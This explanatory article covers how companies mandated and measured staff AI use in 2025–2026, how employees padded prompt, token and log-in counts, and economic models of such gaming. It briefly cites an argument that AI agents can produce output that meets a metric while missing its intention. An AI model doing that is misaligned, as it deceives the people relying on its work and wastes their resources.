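# Gaming of AI usage mandates and adoption metrics in companies

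## How companies came to require AI use and count it

An AI usage mandate is an employer's requirement that staff use artificial intelligence tools in their work. Some mandates set a number, such as 200 requests a month, and attach a penalty. Others only tell managers to consider AI use in performance reviews. To check compliance, employers use adoption metrics, which measure how widely or how heavily staff use AI. Employees can often game these metrics, meaning they raise the number without doing more of what it is meant to measure.

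Mandates to use AI spread among technology companies in 2025 and grew into open competition over usage in the spring of 2026. By December 2026, after the bills had arrived, many large companies had stopped celebrating heavy use but still counted it.

### The tools and the units

A workplace AI assistant is a chat program in which an employee types a request, called a prompt or query, and a language model writes the answer. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes one at a large medical-device company in China. The company built it by further training models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on its own technical documents, customer records and regulatory files, and opened it to all non-production staff on 1 March 2025. A salesperson preparing for a hospital visit could use it to put together an account profile and a sales pitch in about 10 minutes, compared with 40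 to 60 minutes of manual searching.

Coding assistants for programmers, such as GitHub Copilot, suggest or write code on request. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, works towards a given goal over many steps, reading files, writing code and running it. It calls the language model again at each step without waiting for the user to type.

AI models read and write text in small pieces called tokens. According to OpenAI, a token of English is roughly four characters, or three quarters of a word. Companies that buy direct access to a model pay for both input and output tokens. In the example in OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, a customer who sends a request of 10 tokens and gets a reply of 20 pays for 30. The price varies by model, and input, output and cached tokens (text the provider has kept from earlier requests) can each have a different rate. Some models also write internal reasoning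 tokens that never appear in the answer, so a short answer can have a large token count. An agent that calls the model dozens of times can use far more tokens than a person typing questions. According to Zhang (2026), in *从"Token竞赛"到"Token节流"* ("From token race to token saving"), this is why company AI bills roughly tripled even while the price of a single token kept falling.

Office software more often comes with a seat licence, which lets one named employee use the product for a fee that doesn't depend on how much they use it. Zhang writes that Microsoft's 365 Copilot starts at $30 a month per seat, and that customers who want the newer Copilot Cowork agent pay extra based on their usage.

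An active user is a person who performed at least a minimum action in the tool within a set period, such as one prompt in a month. Both the action and the period are choices, and lenient ones give a larger number. Most of these figures come from usage logs, the records a tool automatically keeps of who used it, when and how. Logs vary a lot in detail. The medical-device company's logs hold the full text and time of every query, but the interface showed employees only a running monthly total, and the company used that total to enforce its mandate.

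Companies draw four kinds of number from all this:

| Kind of number | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Seat licences, accounts | Whether anyone uses them |
| Activity | Log-ins, active users, prompts | Whether the use had anything to do with the job |
| Consumption | Tokens, or money spent on them | Whether the result was worth the cost |
| Reported benefit | What employees or managers say about time saved or success | Whether they are right |

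Company leaders tend to report much more benefit from AI than employees do. In a 2025 survey of 1,600 managers and employees worldwide, cited in Huxiu's *AI使用纳入绩效考核* (2026) ("AI use enters performance reviews"), 75% of company leaders thought the past year's AI adoption had succeeded, compared with 45% of employees.

### From encouragement to obligation

In late March 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce software company Shopify, sent staff a memo about AI, which he soon posted on X because it was already leaking. He called effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation of everyone at Shopify", said performance and peer reviews would include questions about it, and told teams to show why AI could not do a job before asking for more people. The memo set no usage target. Lütke wrote that his invitation the previous summer for everyone to experiment with AI "was too much of a suggestion".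 Fortune (2025) described the memo as a sign that AI skills were becoming a core job requirement.

The medical-device company imposed a much stricter requirement in the same weeks. On 31 March its chief executive's office ordered about 5,000 employees to submit at least 200 AI queries a month. Employees who missed the minimum would get a warning the first time and fines if they missed it repeatedly.

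Microsoft followed in June, though the evidence is second-hand. Business Insider obtained an email from Julia Liuson, who ran the company's developer division, and other outlets worked from its report. The reports all quote the email's line that "using AI is no longer optional", but they differ on what managers were supposed to assess. Davis (2025), in *‘No Longer Optional’*, says it was time spent using AI tools, including competitors' tools. Business Today (2025) says it was how often and how well employees used Microsoft's own products. HR Grapevine (2025) quotes the email's vaguer wording, "holistic reflections on an individual's performance and impact", and adds that Microsoft was considering a formal metric for the next fiscal year. It is hard to tell from these reports whether the amount of AI use counted in 2025, but an employee reading the news could reasonably have assumed that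 it did.

Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, told the Cheeky Pint podcast that the company had bought licences for two coding assistants and that he had heard it might take several quarters to get engineers started, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Coinbase CEO urged engineers to use AI*. Armstrong gave them until the end of the week to sign up. Engineers who missed the deadline had to explain why at a Saturday meeting, and Coinbase fired some who had no good reason. The requirement was easy to meet despite the severe penalty, since Armstrong told engineers that they did not have to use the tools every day yet.

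Over the following year, some companies made AI use part of formal reviews and promotion decisions. Meta's head of human resources, Janelle Gale, told employees that "AI-driven impact" would be one focus of their 2026 assessments, according to Huxiu's *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026) ("When tokens become performance"). In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that the consultancy Accenture had linked promotion to AI use. Huxiu describes similar rules in China. Alibaba and Meituan added AI indicators to staff objectives or reviews, and an unnamed internet company in Shenzhen wanted AI to generate more than 80% of its programmers' code and tied their quarterly ratings to that target. Luo Fuli, who leads work on large models at Xiaomi, said publicly that team members who held fewer than 100 AI conversations a day could resign.

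Tokenmaxxing, the popular name for using as many tokens as possible, often to look productive, peaked in the spring of 2026. Employees at Meta and Amazon could see their names on internal usage leaderboards. In March Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if a developer paid $500,000 a year did not use at least $250,000 worth of tokens. In April a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia told the Wall Street Journal that "we all should be tokenmaxxing". *What is tokenmaxxing?* (Bergmann, 2026), an explainer from IBM, points out that both had money at stake, since Nvidia sells the hardware that produces the tokens and Sequoia owns shares in several of the companies that sell them. IBM sells competing AI products and consulting, but its observation is still correct.

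The enthusiasm ended mostly because of cost. By the end of April, Uber had spent its entire 2026 AI budget, and its chief operating officer said the spending was "harder to justify" without a demonstrable link to better products. The heaviest corporate users were paying around $7,500 per employee per month, according to Ramp AI Index figures cited in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026). *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by mid-June Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping employees' use and Amazon had dropped its leaderboard. In July, the Associated Press report *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026) cited Vincent Gusdorf of Moody's Ratings, who said that companies grasped how expensive the tools were once the bills began to arrive. A little over a year after Liuson's email, Microsoft was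 telling its engineers to calm down and setting new token limits, according to *'Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for'* (Moore, 2026).

Not every company changed course. A head of engineering at the data company Databricks said in June that tokenmaxxing continued there because engineers had no budget limit. In November, the Washington Post still found employers that required a specific number of tokens or a certain amount of time on AI platforms. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) reproduces a long excerpt from the Post's article.

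A newer approach is to expect employees to use AI without setting a quota. *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (Stoller, 2026) describes the cybersecurity company Mimecast, which considers AI in year-end reviews but gives no credit for volume of use or hours saved. About half of its employees have set themselves "AI growth goals", such as earning a certificate or learning to build a team of agents. However, managers also receive regular automated reports on each employee's AI use and token efficiency, and employees who do not adopt the "AI-native mindset" are likely to be rated below expectations. Staff may therefore still monitor their own usage figures.

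### Why employers counted

Companies introduced mandates because they had paid for AI tools that sat unused. In the first month after the medical-device company opened its assistant, only 14.8% of employees submitted a query. Copilot had also struggled to catch on inside Microsoft, which had a further reason to care because it sells the product. Huxiu argues that large technology firms have difficulty selling customers an AI product that their own staff avoid.

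Learning to use AI also takes time, and the effort comes before the benefit. Lütke argues in his memo that people acquire the skill by using AI a lot, and that many give up when a first prompt does not return what they wanted. On that view, a mandate keeps people trying through a bad first week. Gong and colleagues accept this argument in part, and they saw many first-time users once the 200-query rule began. But they also list reasons for holding back that practice does not remove, such as the fear of showing an employer that AI can do one's job. One worker told Huxiu of deliberately leaving the AI's mistakes uncorrected, for fear of being dismissed once it had learned the work. Arvind Karunakaran, a management researcher at Stanford, says in the Washington Post excerpt that mandates may raise productivity in the short term, but that over time employees tend to feel devalued and start to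 comply mindlessly.

The value of AI is also hard to observe. If a feature ships a few days early, a manager cannot easily tell how much of that was due to the AI, the programmer or luck, but tokens and prompts are already in the logs. According to Huxiu, companies counted how much people used AI because they could not work out what it had created. Bergmann quotes Neil Dhar, a consulting executive at IBM, as saying that leaderboards appeared "in the absence of true metrics". Fear of falling behind competitors made companies less willing to wait for better metrics.

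Counting AI use is not a mistake in itself. Jake Paul, an analyst at the research firm Kyle and Co, distinguished between measuring adoption and measuring performance when he spoke to Roy Maurer of SHRM, the American association for human resources professionals, in June 2026. A company can use logs to answer the adoption question, "Are they using it?" But "tokens per quarter" is a performance metric, and once pay depends on it, Paul said, performative work is "the rational employee response".

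### Goodhart's law

Paul was restating an idea from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply. Each country tended to target the measure of money that had shown the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of the relationships between money and income had broken down, most severely for the measures that central banks had targeted. The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked on this at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, saying that any statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

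Goodhart recalled in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that his law was a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. The best-known version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote about audits of British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

In Goodhart's account, people change their behaviour to meet a target, and the authority that set it may ignore manipulation it notices because it also wants to report success. A manager who has promised the board 90% adoption has the same incentive.

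### Filler, waste and exaggeration

Press reports tend to file every inflated AI figure under tokenmaxxing, which mixes up three kinds of behaviour.

Filler use means an employee using AI only to raise a usage count. According to Gong and colleagues, the usual forms are repeating a prompt, asking something trivial, and submitting queries unrelated to the job.

In wasteful use, the employee wants the output, but producing it costs more than it should. Cox (2026) reported in *The Tokenpocalypse Is Here* that, according to leaked audio from Accenture, a big source of token consumption was employees converting PDF files into presentation slides. The slides were presumably needed, but a monthly token total doesn't distinguish these conversions from filler. The two problems need different remedies. Dropping a usage target removes the reason for filler, but employees will keep converting PDFs this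 way until someone offers a cheaper method.

Employees sometimes report AI use when they used no AI at all. Huxiu describes employees who had to present plans they had written themselves as AI-generated to get them approved. Such false claims increase the AI use that employees report but not the use recorded in the company's logs, whereas filler increases logged use. If employees report much more AI use than the logs record, exaggeration is one possible explanation. Another is hidden use, meaning real work with AI that the employer's systems do not record, such as work done on a personal account.

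## Why a usage target invites gaming

An employer that counts prompts wants results the count doesn't measure, such as a better sales pitch or working code. Economists have studied this mismatch for decades, mostly in schools, sales teams and public agencies. Their models predict that employees under a usage target will send some prompts only to raise the count, and give a rough idea of how many.

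### Rewarding the part of a job that is easy to count

The management scholar Steven Kerr named the problem in the title of his 1975 article, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. One of his examples was universities, which hope for good teaching but reward professors mainly for their publications. The professors are responding sensibly to their incentives, and so is an employee who pads a prompt count to avoid a warning.

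*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers what an employer should do when it can measure only some of a worker's tasks. In the model, the worker divides attention among several tasks, so a bonus for one encourages that task but also draws attention away from the others. The paper's opening example is a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and give up encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

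Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people will do a certain amount of work without any bonus. Under this assumption, if one essential task is impossible to measure, the best bonus on the measurable task is zero, even if the employer can measure that task perfectly. Any positive bonus would draw all of the worker's attention to the measurable task. The employer does better to pay a fixed wage and ask the worker to divide the time sensibly. In AI-assisted work, checking the model's answers is plausibly an essential task that no usage log records.

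The economist George Baker examined a different flaw in 1992. A measure can track value on average and still be a poor basis for pay if the extra things people do to raise it don't also raise value. In Baker's model, the worker knows more than the employer about each situation. An employee, for instance, can often tell whether AI is likely to help with a task. But every prompt adds one to the count whether or not it helps, so a bonus based on the count gives the employee no reason to pick the useful occasions. As Holmstrom and Milgrom summarise Baker's result, the best incentives are weaker than standard theory would suggest. This is also one way Goodhart's law comes about, because people used to prompt when they had a reason to, and the prompts added after the target is set are made to raise the count.

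### A model of real use and filler

A small model quantifies these arguments. It builds on Holmstrom and Milgrom's remark that, if a worker can manipulate the measure by wasting some resources, the best incentive balances that waste against the genuine work the incentive encourages.

Let a₁ be the amount of real use and a₂ the amount of filler. The firm gains one unit of value from each unit of real use and nothing from filler. Its logs record only the total, a₁ + a₂, and it pays the worker b for each unit logged. Real use takes a₁²/2 in effort and filler takes a₂²/(2k), so each additional unit of either takes more effort than the last. The larger k is, the less effort filler takes.

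The worker chooses a₁ and a₂ to make pay minus effort as large as possible:

b(a₁ + a₂) − a₁²/2 − a₂²/(2k)

A worker adds real use until the effort of one more unit equals the reward for it, b. That effort is a₁, so the worker stops at a₁ = b. One more unit of filler takes a₂/k effort, so the worker stops at a₂ = kb. Filler therefore makes up kb/(b + kb) = k/(1+k) of the count. This share does not depend on b, so lowering the reward per unit reduces real use and filler in the same proportion.

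The firm then chooses b. The reward only moves money from the firm to the worker, and the firm can offset it by adjusting the base salary. But the salary has to compensate the worker for all their effort, including effort spent on filler, or the worker will leave. So the firm should maximise value minus the cost of both kinds of effort, which is b − (1+k)b²/2. This is largest at b = 1/(1+k).

| Cheapness of filler | Filler share of count | Best reward b | Real use | Filler | Total count | Net gain |
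|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 (filler impossible) | 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| k = 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| k = 9 | 90% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.05 |

The total count is 1 in every row, so three firms that each chose the best reward would see identical usage figures, even though one gets ten times as much real use as another.

A firm that overlooks filler would set b = 1, the full value of a useful unit. If k = 1, its net gain is then zero. If k = 9, the count rises to 10, which looks like a success, but the worker has put in five units of effort to produce one unit of value, for a net loss of 4. At that k, any reward above 0.2 leaves the firm worse off than no reward.

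Many mandates set a minimum number of prompts instead of a reward per prompt. Lowering the minimum improves the mix of real and filler prompts, whereas lowering a reward per prompt does not. Suppose that k = 9 and that an employee would send 50 useful prompts a month without a mandate. If the firm requires 150 and the penalty is large enough to matter, the employee has to send another 100. The easiest way is to split them as before, into 90 filler and 10 real, so 60% of the total is filler. If the firm requires only 100, the extra 50 are split into 45 filler and 5 real, and filler falls to 45% of the total. A quota of 50 or less would produce no filler from this employee, but no additional use either.

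### Unattended agents and the token bill

The effort needed to produce filler depends on the tool. With a chat assistant, someone has to type or paste each filler prompt, which soon becomes tedious. An agent keeps adding to the count after a single instruction, while the employee does something else. Agents make real work easier too, but somebody still has to decide what the work is and check the result. Filler needs neither step, so the effort it takes relative to real work falls, and k rises. At k = 99, filler makes up 99% of the count and the best reward is 0.01.

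*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) makes a similar argument about the whole economy. AI drives the cost of any measurable task towards zero, but checking the result is still limited by human time. Agents can then use real resources to produce output that satisfies a metric but not the intention behind it. The argument is theoretical, so it gives a reason to expect filler from agents but no estimate of how common it is.

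Under a flat seat licence, a filler prompt wastes little beyond the employee's time. When the firm pays by the token, it also pays for the filler. If each unit of use costs c in tokens, the best reward falls to 1/(1+k) − c. If tokens cost a tenth of what a useful unit is worth, c = 0.1, and the best reward drops from 0.5 to 0.4 when k = 1 and from 0.1 to zero when k = 9. When k = 9, the firm should therefore not reward employees for meeting any usage target, even though each real use is still worth ten times what its tokens cost.

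### What sales quotas cost

Gaming is easier to measure in sales commissions than in AI use, because every deal has a date and a price. Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studied a large business software seller whose commission rates rose with a salesperson's quarterly sales. Salespeople gave customers much lower prices to get deals signed in the quarter that paid them best. The mispricing cost the company 6–8% of its revenue.

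The incentive to do this was large. In *Paying $30,000 for a Gold Star*, Larkin gives a representative commission schedule from such a company. A $250,000 sale earns 2% ($5,000) if it is the salesperson's only sale that quarter, but 24% ($60,000) if the salesperson has more than $6 million of other sales that quarter. According to The Baseline Scenario's *The Cost of Comp Plans* (2014), the 2014 estimate is based on 412 salespeople over seven years, with an average deal of about $350,000. For each deal, Larkin calculated what the salesperson would have earned by closing it a quarter earlier or later, and estimated how much extra discount the salesperson gave to get the better date.

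The 6–8% figure is little help in estimating how much AI use is filler. Larkin's salespeople made real software sales, and gaming changed only the date and price. Filler prompts produce nothing useful, though each costs far less than a discount on a $350,000 deal. The study's lesson for AI mandates is that skilled, well-paid staff will work out a reward formula in detail and act on it at their employer's expense.

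Managers do the same when they have targets of their own. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, used records from 244 firms to study sales managers who were close to a quota. Such managers gain from keeping weak salespeople and lowering those salespeople's quotas. Benson estimates that this motive explains 13–15% of the quota changes and retentions among poor performers. A manager who has promised the board high AI adoption is in a similar position.

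### Rankings without pay

In the model, b stands for anything an employee gains from a higher count, including admiration or a smaller chance of dismissal. A company that publishes usage figures "for information only" may therefore create an incentive without intending to.

Larkin studied how much salespeople at a software company valued recognition. Each year, the company admitted its top 10% of salespeople to a club that carried no cash prize. Members got a gold star on their business cards, an email from the chief executive to all staff, and a short trip worth at most $2,000. Near the end of the year, some salespeople had to choose between closing a deal in time to qualify and delaying it to earn a larger commission. From their choices, Larkin estimated that the average salesperson valued membership at about $27,000, at a company where average pay was around $150,000. Larkin found no later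 benefit in sales, promotions or job moves that could explain this value. The estimate is probably too high for office staff in general, because it comes from people near the cut-off in a competitive occupation.

Targets can also motivate people as shared goals. In *Kinks as Goals*, Kuhn and Yu (2021) found that sales teams bunched at the points where their commission rate changed. They argue that the teams adopted these convenient numbers as goals and got satisfaction from reaching them, apart from the money.

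An employee who suspects that low users will be made redundant first also has a reason to raise their count, even if no policy mentions it. Vague warnings, such as the Microsoft email of June 2025, may be enough to create this fear. This pressure is harder to manage than a bonus because the firm doesn't choose how strong it is. Unlike a quota, a ranking gives employees no fixed point at which they can stop. The safe level depends on everyone else's usage, and each person's filler raises it for the rest.

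### The case for a target at the start

None of this rules out a usage target. Lütke's point that people learn to use AI by using it a lot still holds, and Gong and colleagues note that limited gaming may be tolerable if the target overcomes inertia.

To include this learning in the model, suppose that each unit of real use also teaches the worker something that will be worth L to the firm later. The best reward in the model becomes (1+L)/(1+k). With k = 9, it doubles from 0.1 without learning to 0.2 when L = 1, meaning that the lesson is worth as much as the work. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, too, a bonus on one task is more attractive if doing that task makes the rest of the job easier, as practice with AI might.

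But as people become competent, they have less left to learn, so L falls towards zero and the reward should fall with it. Those who found the tool useful will keep using it without a target, and a continuing target mostly adds filler. The argument therefore supports only a temporary target, and only if enough employees try real tasks while meeting it, because someone who pastes in the same question 50 times learns very little.

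Deciding when to end a usage target is difficult. Gong and colleagues point out that lowering the target too soon may slow further experimentation if useful habits are still forming. If the target is mainly producing filler, lowering it removes the filler. The employer cannot know in advance which is true, so lowering the target is partly a way to find out.

### Revising the measure

Employers and employees both keep learning while a target is in place. The best-documented example is a US job training programme for poor people. From 1982, the federal government gave modest budget bonuses to local training centres that met performance standards. The main measure was the share of trainees who had a job on the day the centre closed their case. Under the previous programme, centres had avoided recording failures by keeping some people's cases open for two or three years after the last contact.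 The Department of Labor therefore made centres close any case after 90 days without services.

Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, describe how job training centres used the 90 days they had to close a trainee's case after training ended. The centres closed the cases of trainees with jobs on the last day of training. They kept the others open, closed each one as soon as the trainee found work, and closed the cases of those still without work on day 90. If the centres had reported everyone on the last day of training, their average employment rate would have been 20 percent lower. The centres that timed their reports this way the most also had the smallest earnings gains per trainee. Courty and Marschke conclude that timing the paperwork took resources away from training, although weak centres may also have had more need to game the measure.

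In 1990, the department began phasing in measures of employment and earnings over the three months after a case closed. This made timing tricks less useful but led to other tactics. Nine of the eleven administrators who answered a survey question said case managers had started to monitor people until the three months ended. Some centres paid for childcare or transport during those months, and case managers pressed employers to keep trainees until the third month. All the administrators said contact stopped after the three months.

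Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Dynamics of Performance-Measurement Systems*, turned this history into a general model in which an organisation learns how people game a measure only after adopting it. In a discussion-paper version, Marschke and Courty test the main prediction, that the correlation between the measure and the real goal changes once the measure is in use. If the correlation does change, a company cannot justify a target for prompts by showing that heavy users were its best performers before the target existed.

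In *Learning to Game the System*, Li, Mukherjee and Vasconcelos (2020) study when a firm should replace a measure. In their model, a worker does not know at first which parts of the job are safe to neglect. A worker who neglects one and gets away with it learns how to do it again. If replacing measures is not too costly, the firm may do best to switch them at random, before anyone has exploited the current one, so that this knowledge soon becomes useless. If workers would discover a measure's weaknesses just by doing the job, it can be better to keep the measure for a fixed time and then replace it.

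Usage counts probably belong in the second category. Employees can see from the first day that any prompt raises the total. They only have to learn whether anyone reads the prompts, which they can do by repeating questions for a month and seeing whether anyone complains. An employer that wants the early benefits of a usage target would do better to announce the target with an end date than to wait for signs of gaming.

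## Seat licences, log-ins and active users

The simplest adoption metrics count how many seats a company bought and how many people used them. They are also among the easiest to game, because one click can be enough to count someone as a user. The click wastes almost nothing, but the inflated figure does harm when the company uses it to decide whether to renew the licences or buy more.

### From purchase to dashboard

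A company buys seats and assigns them to named employees. Some of those employees try the tool, and a few come to rely on it. The count shrinks at each step, and a company can present any of these counts as "adoption". Microsoft 365 Copilot is a useful example because Microsoft publishes its metric definitions.

Microsoft calls everyone with a Copilot licence an enabled user. Its "active users rate" is the number of active users divided by the number of enabled users. The rate therefore leaves out employees without a licence and seats that a customer never assigned.

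According to *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026), the Copilot Dashboard counts someone as an active user if they performed at least one intentional action in a supported application in the past 28 days. Heather Poulsen (2024), a community manager at Microsoft, told a customer that opening the Copilot pane in Word is not enough. The person has to use an AI feature. But one such action every 28 days, or about 13 a year, keeps an employee active all year.

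Microsoft also has a stricter scheme, which sorts people into five tiers based on the past 12 weeks. According to Young, a habitual user used Copilot in at least nine of those weeks, and a power user is a habitual user who averages at least 15 Copilot actions a week. Everyone else is a novice, low or non-user. Microsoft says it based the rule on research into habits and on its own usage data, but it cites no study. The full scheme comes as sample code for analysts. A view of power users became generally available in the dashboard itself only in August 2026, according to Microsoft's product roadmap.

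### One firm, five adoption rates

Suppose a firm with 2,000 employees buys 1,000 Copilot seats and assigns 900 of them. Over the next 12 weeks, 150 licence holders never use Copilot, and 200 try it in the first month and then stop. Another 300 use it once every four weeks, 130 use it every other week, and 120 use it in at least nine of the 12 weeks. Forty of those 120 average 15 or more actions a week.

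| Who counts as an adopter | People | Share of licence holders | Share of all employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone with a licence | 900 | 100% | 45% |
| Used Copilot at least once in 12 weeks | 750 | 83% | 38% |
| Used it at least once in the past 28 days | 550 | 61% | 28% |
| Habitual user | 120 | 13% | 6% |
| Power user | 40 | 4% | 2% |

The firm can choose among these rates without falsifying anything. In a separate adoption report, Microsoft lets the analyst decide whether "active" means one active day in the whole period, one every four weeks or one every week. A day counts as active if the user takes at least one action. Switching from the first option to the second would lower this firm's rate from 83% to 61%.

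The firm could also raise the 61% quickly in two ways. It could send a reminder to the 350 licence holders who were inactive in the past 28 days. If each of them clicked once, the rate would reach 100%. Or it could withdraw their licences. The remaining 550 holders are all active, so the next month's rate would also be 100%, and the habitual share would rise from 13% to 22% without anyone using Copilot more. Withdrawing idle licences saves money and is often sensible, but the higher rate is not evidence of growing use.

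The upper tiers take more effort to fake, but one click in each of nine weeks is enough to count as a habitual user, and an employee could become a power user by having Copilot rewrite the same email 15 times a week.

A real organisation shows a similar spread. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Usage Update*, an internal notice from the insurance standards body ACORD, reports that 92 of 93 licence holders (98.9%) were active users. But 23 of them had used Copilot on five days or fewer in the past 28, and only two had used it on 21 days or more, which ACORD called "the target behavior". That target is too strict, since 28 days contain only 20 weekdays. A fairer estimate of near-daily use is the 16 people (17%) who used Copilot on at least 16 days.

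### What vendors tell investors

Microsoft first disclosed its number of paid Copilot seats in January 2026, when it had 15 million, compared with 450 million commercial Microsoft 365 subscribers. Foley (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* that the seat count excluded consumer subscriptions and people who use Copilot Chat without a paid Copilot licence. The count passed 20 million in April and 30 million by Microsoft's July 2026 earnings call. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an advisory firm that follows the company, put the July figure at roughly 7% of commercial subscribers and said many customers were getting discounts of 20–40%.

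Seat counts are at least hard to inflate, because somebody has to pay for each seat. Microsoft's broader counts are much larger. In October 2025 it reported 150 million monthly users of its Copilots, including those for consumers, and 900 million monthly users of "AI features" across its products. The 900 million figure is 60 times the number of paid seats the company disclosed three months later.

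Microsoft has been less precise about how much people use the paid product. On the July call its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that average weekly engagement was "on par with Outlook and Teams", but he gave no user count and did not define engagement. If the average covers only people who use Copilot, employees who never use their licences do not lower it. Law (2026), in *Copilot’s Weekly Engagement Now Matches Outlook and Teams*, noted that this was the third measure of Copilot use in seven months. In January Nadella had reported that daily users of the standalone Copilot app had nearly tripled in a year. The analytics firm Sensor Tower then estimated that the app had around six million daily users in February. These measures cannot be checked against one another because they cover different products or different kinds of use.

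Nadella also said in July that customers now reach "high usage" within days of deployment, when it used to take months. He meant that more than 80% of a customer's users are active in a month. If "active" has the same meaning as in the dashboard, each of those users has done at least one thing with Copilot. Reaching that level within days shows that people tried the tool, perhaps at a training session, but habits take longer to form.

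In October, Microsoft gave growth rates but no new user numbers, Millward (2026) observed in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*. Daily users had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year, according to the *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Such rapid growth makes it unlikely that the new seats are all idle, but without a starting number, investors cannot work out what share of seats people use daily.

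Counts of logged events can also overstate deliberate use. Microsoft said in July that customers had used Purview, its compliance software, to audit more than 50 billion Copilot interactions. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Cloud Revenues Reach $54.5 Billion in FY26 Q3* (2026) points out that many such events are automatic, as when Word summarises a document without being asked. The active-user definition excludes these events by requiring an intentional action.

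Critics of Copilot have relied on weak numbers too. In July 2026 several outlets reported that only 20–30% of paid seats were in use each week. Digital Trends attributed the figure to unnamed "enterprise surveys", and *Copilot is everywhere in Windows 11, but almost nobody is paying* (Windows Latest, 2026) referred to an "industry report". Readers cannot check who was surveyed, so the figure is not a good reason to reject Microsoft's account.

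OpenAI's figures have similar gaps. According to Fortune (2026), the company said its business users were sending 30% more messages than a few months earlier. The increase could come from longer conversations, new tasks or filler, and the percentage does not show how many licensed employees send no messages. Microsoft reported 50 million GitHub Copilot users in July without stating how recently they had used it.

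### How deeply people use the tools

Young points out that a dashboard of active users counts an employee who samples an assistant twice a week the same as one whose work it has transformed. ActivTrak, which sells software that monitors what employees do on their computers, has tried to measure the difference by time, using 443 million hours of activity by 163,638 employees at 1,111 companies. According to *What 443M Hours of Work Data Tells Us About AI Adoption* (Altemus, 2026), 80% of employees used AI in 2025, but 57% of those users spent less than 1% of their working hours in AI tools, which is less than 24 minutes in a 40-hour week.

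This probably understates how much people use AI. ActivTrak tells customers to compare themselves with the finding by looking at their website and application usage, so time spent on AI features inside Word or an email program may count as ordinary Word or email time. An agent can also work for an hour after a minute of instruction, and a short query is sometimes very useful. The finding is still good evidence that most active users spend little of their day with AI.

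A later analysis, *Productivity Lab Findings* (Altemus, 2026), followed 120,620 workers at 1,009 organisations from late 2025 to mid-2026. By the second quarter of 2026, 27% were light users, 14% used AI regularly to carry out tasks, and 2% had reached the deepest stage, which requires frequent daily use and more than 10% of time spent actively in AI applications. These three groups make up 43% of workers, far below the 80% that ActivTrak had reported for 2025. The samples differ, and people may have more chances to count as users over a full year than over a quarter, but Altemus does not explain the gap. A company could look far ahead or far behind depending on which ActivTrak figure it used for comparison.

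Deeper use isn't necessarily better, either. In *ActivTrak CEO*, the company's chief executive, Farris (2026), argues that most employees should aim for the middle stage. At that stage, 75% of people worked at what ActivTrak considers a healthy level, about five points higher than among the deepest users, who did no better than non-users. Altemus takes a more favourable view of the deepest users because they had shorter workdays. Both are interpreting correlations, and people in different jobs may use AI differently. ActivTrak had a commercial reason to stress that licence and log-in counts are inadequate, because it was preparing to launch its own dashboard for measuring AI adoption.

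In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) used a language model to classify 175,274 prompts sent to Copilot Chat in one week of February 2026. Almost 60% were requests for information or for improvements to existing text. The researchers estimate that 82–89% of Copilot Chat use is for work and about 10% is personal.

These results make it unlikely that obviously off-task prompts account for most Copilot Chat use. They cannot rule out filler that looks like work, because the classifier would put a pointless request to polish a paragraph in the same category as a useful one. The study reports shares of all prompts rather than prompts per person, so a small group of heavy users could account for much of the total. It combines free and paid users, and it excludes Copilot features used within documents and emails, as well as data that has to stay in the EU.

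From June to September 2025, the share of Copilot prompts used to find information fell from 38% to 33%, while the share used to improve text rose from under 22% to 28.5%. Counts and colleagues interpret this as a sign that use is deepening. They may be right, but using Copilot to polish an email does not obviously involve more reliance on AI than using it to find a company policy.

### Log-ins and promotion

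In February 2026, Accenture told associate directors and senior managers that they would need "regular adoption" of AI to reach leadership positions. The consultancy also began collecting some senior employees' weekly log-ins to its AI tools, according to *Accenture links top-level promotions to use of its AI tools* (2026), a Financial Times report carried in The Irish Times. According to an internal email, use of key tools would be "a visible input to talent discussions". Fortune (2026) reported that this would apply to that summer's leadership promotions.

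Information Age reported that Accenture tracked log-ins to two in-house platforms, one of them reportedly AI Refinery, which Accenture built with Nvidia. A manager could satisfy a weekly log-in count by opening each platform once and closing it again. Microsoft, by contrast, does not count someone as an active Copilot user merely for opening it. The log-in count could also miss real work, because a manager who used only a different AI tool all week would not appear in either platform's logs.

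Some employees called the AI tools "broken slop generators", according to The Decoder. If they were right, it would make sense for someone seeking promotion to log in and then do the work another way. The reporting establishes that this incentive existed, but not how many people acted on it. Log-ins were also only one input to promotion decisions, so a panel that asked candidates what they had done with AI could have found out who had done little more than log in.

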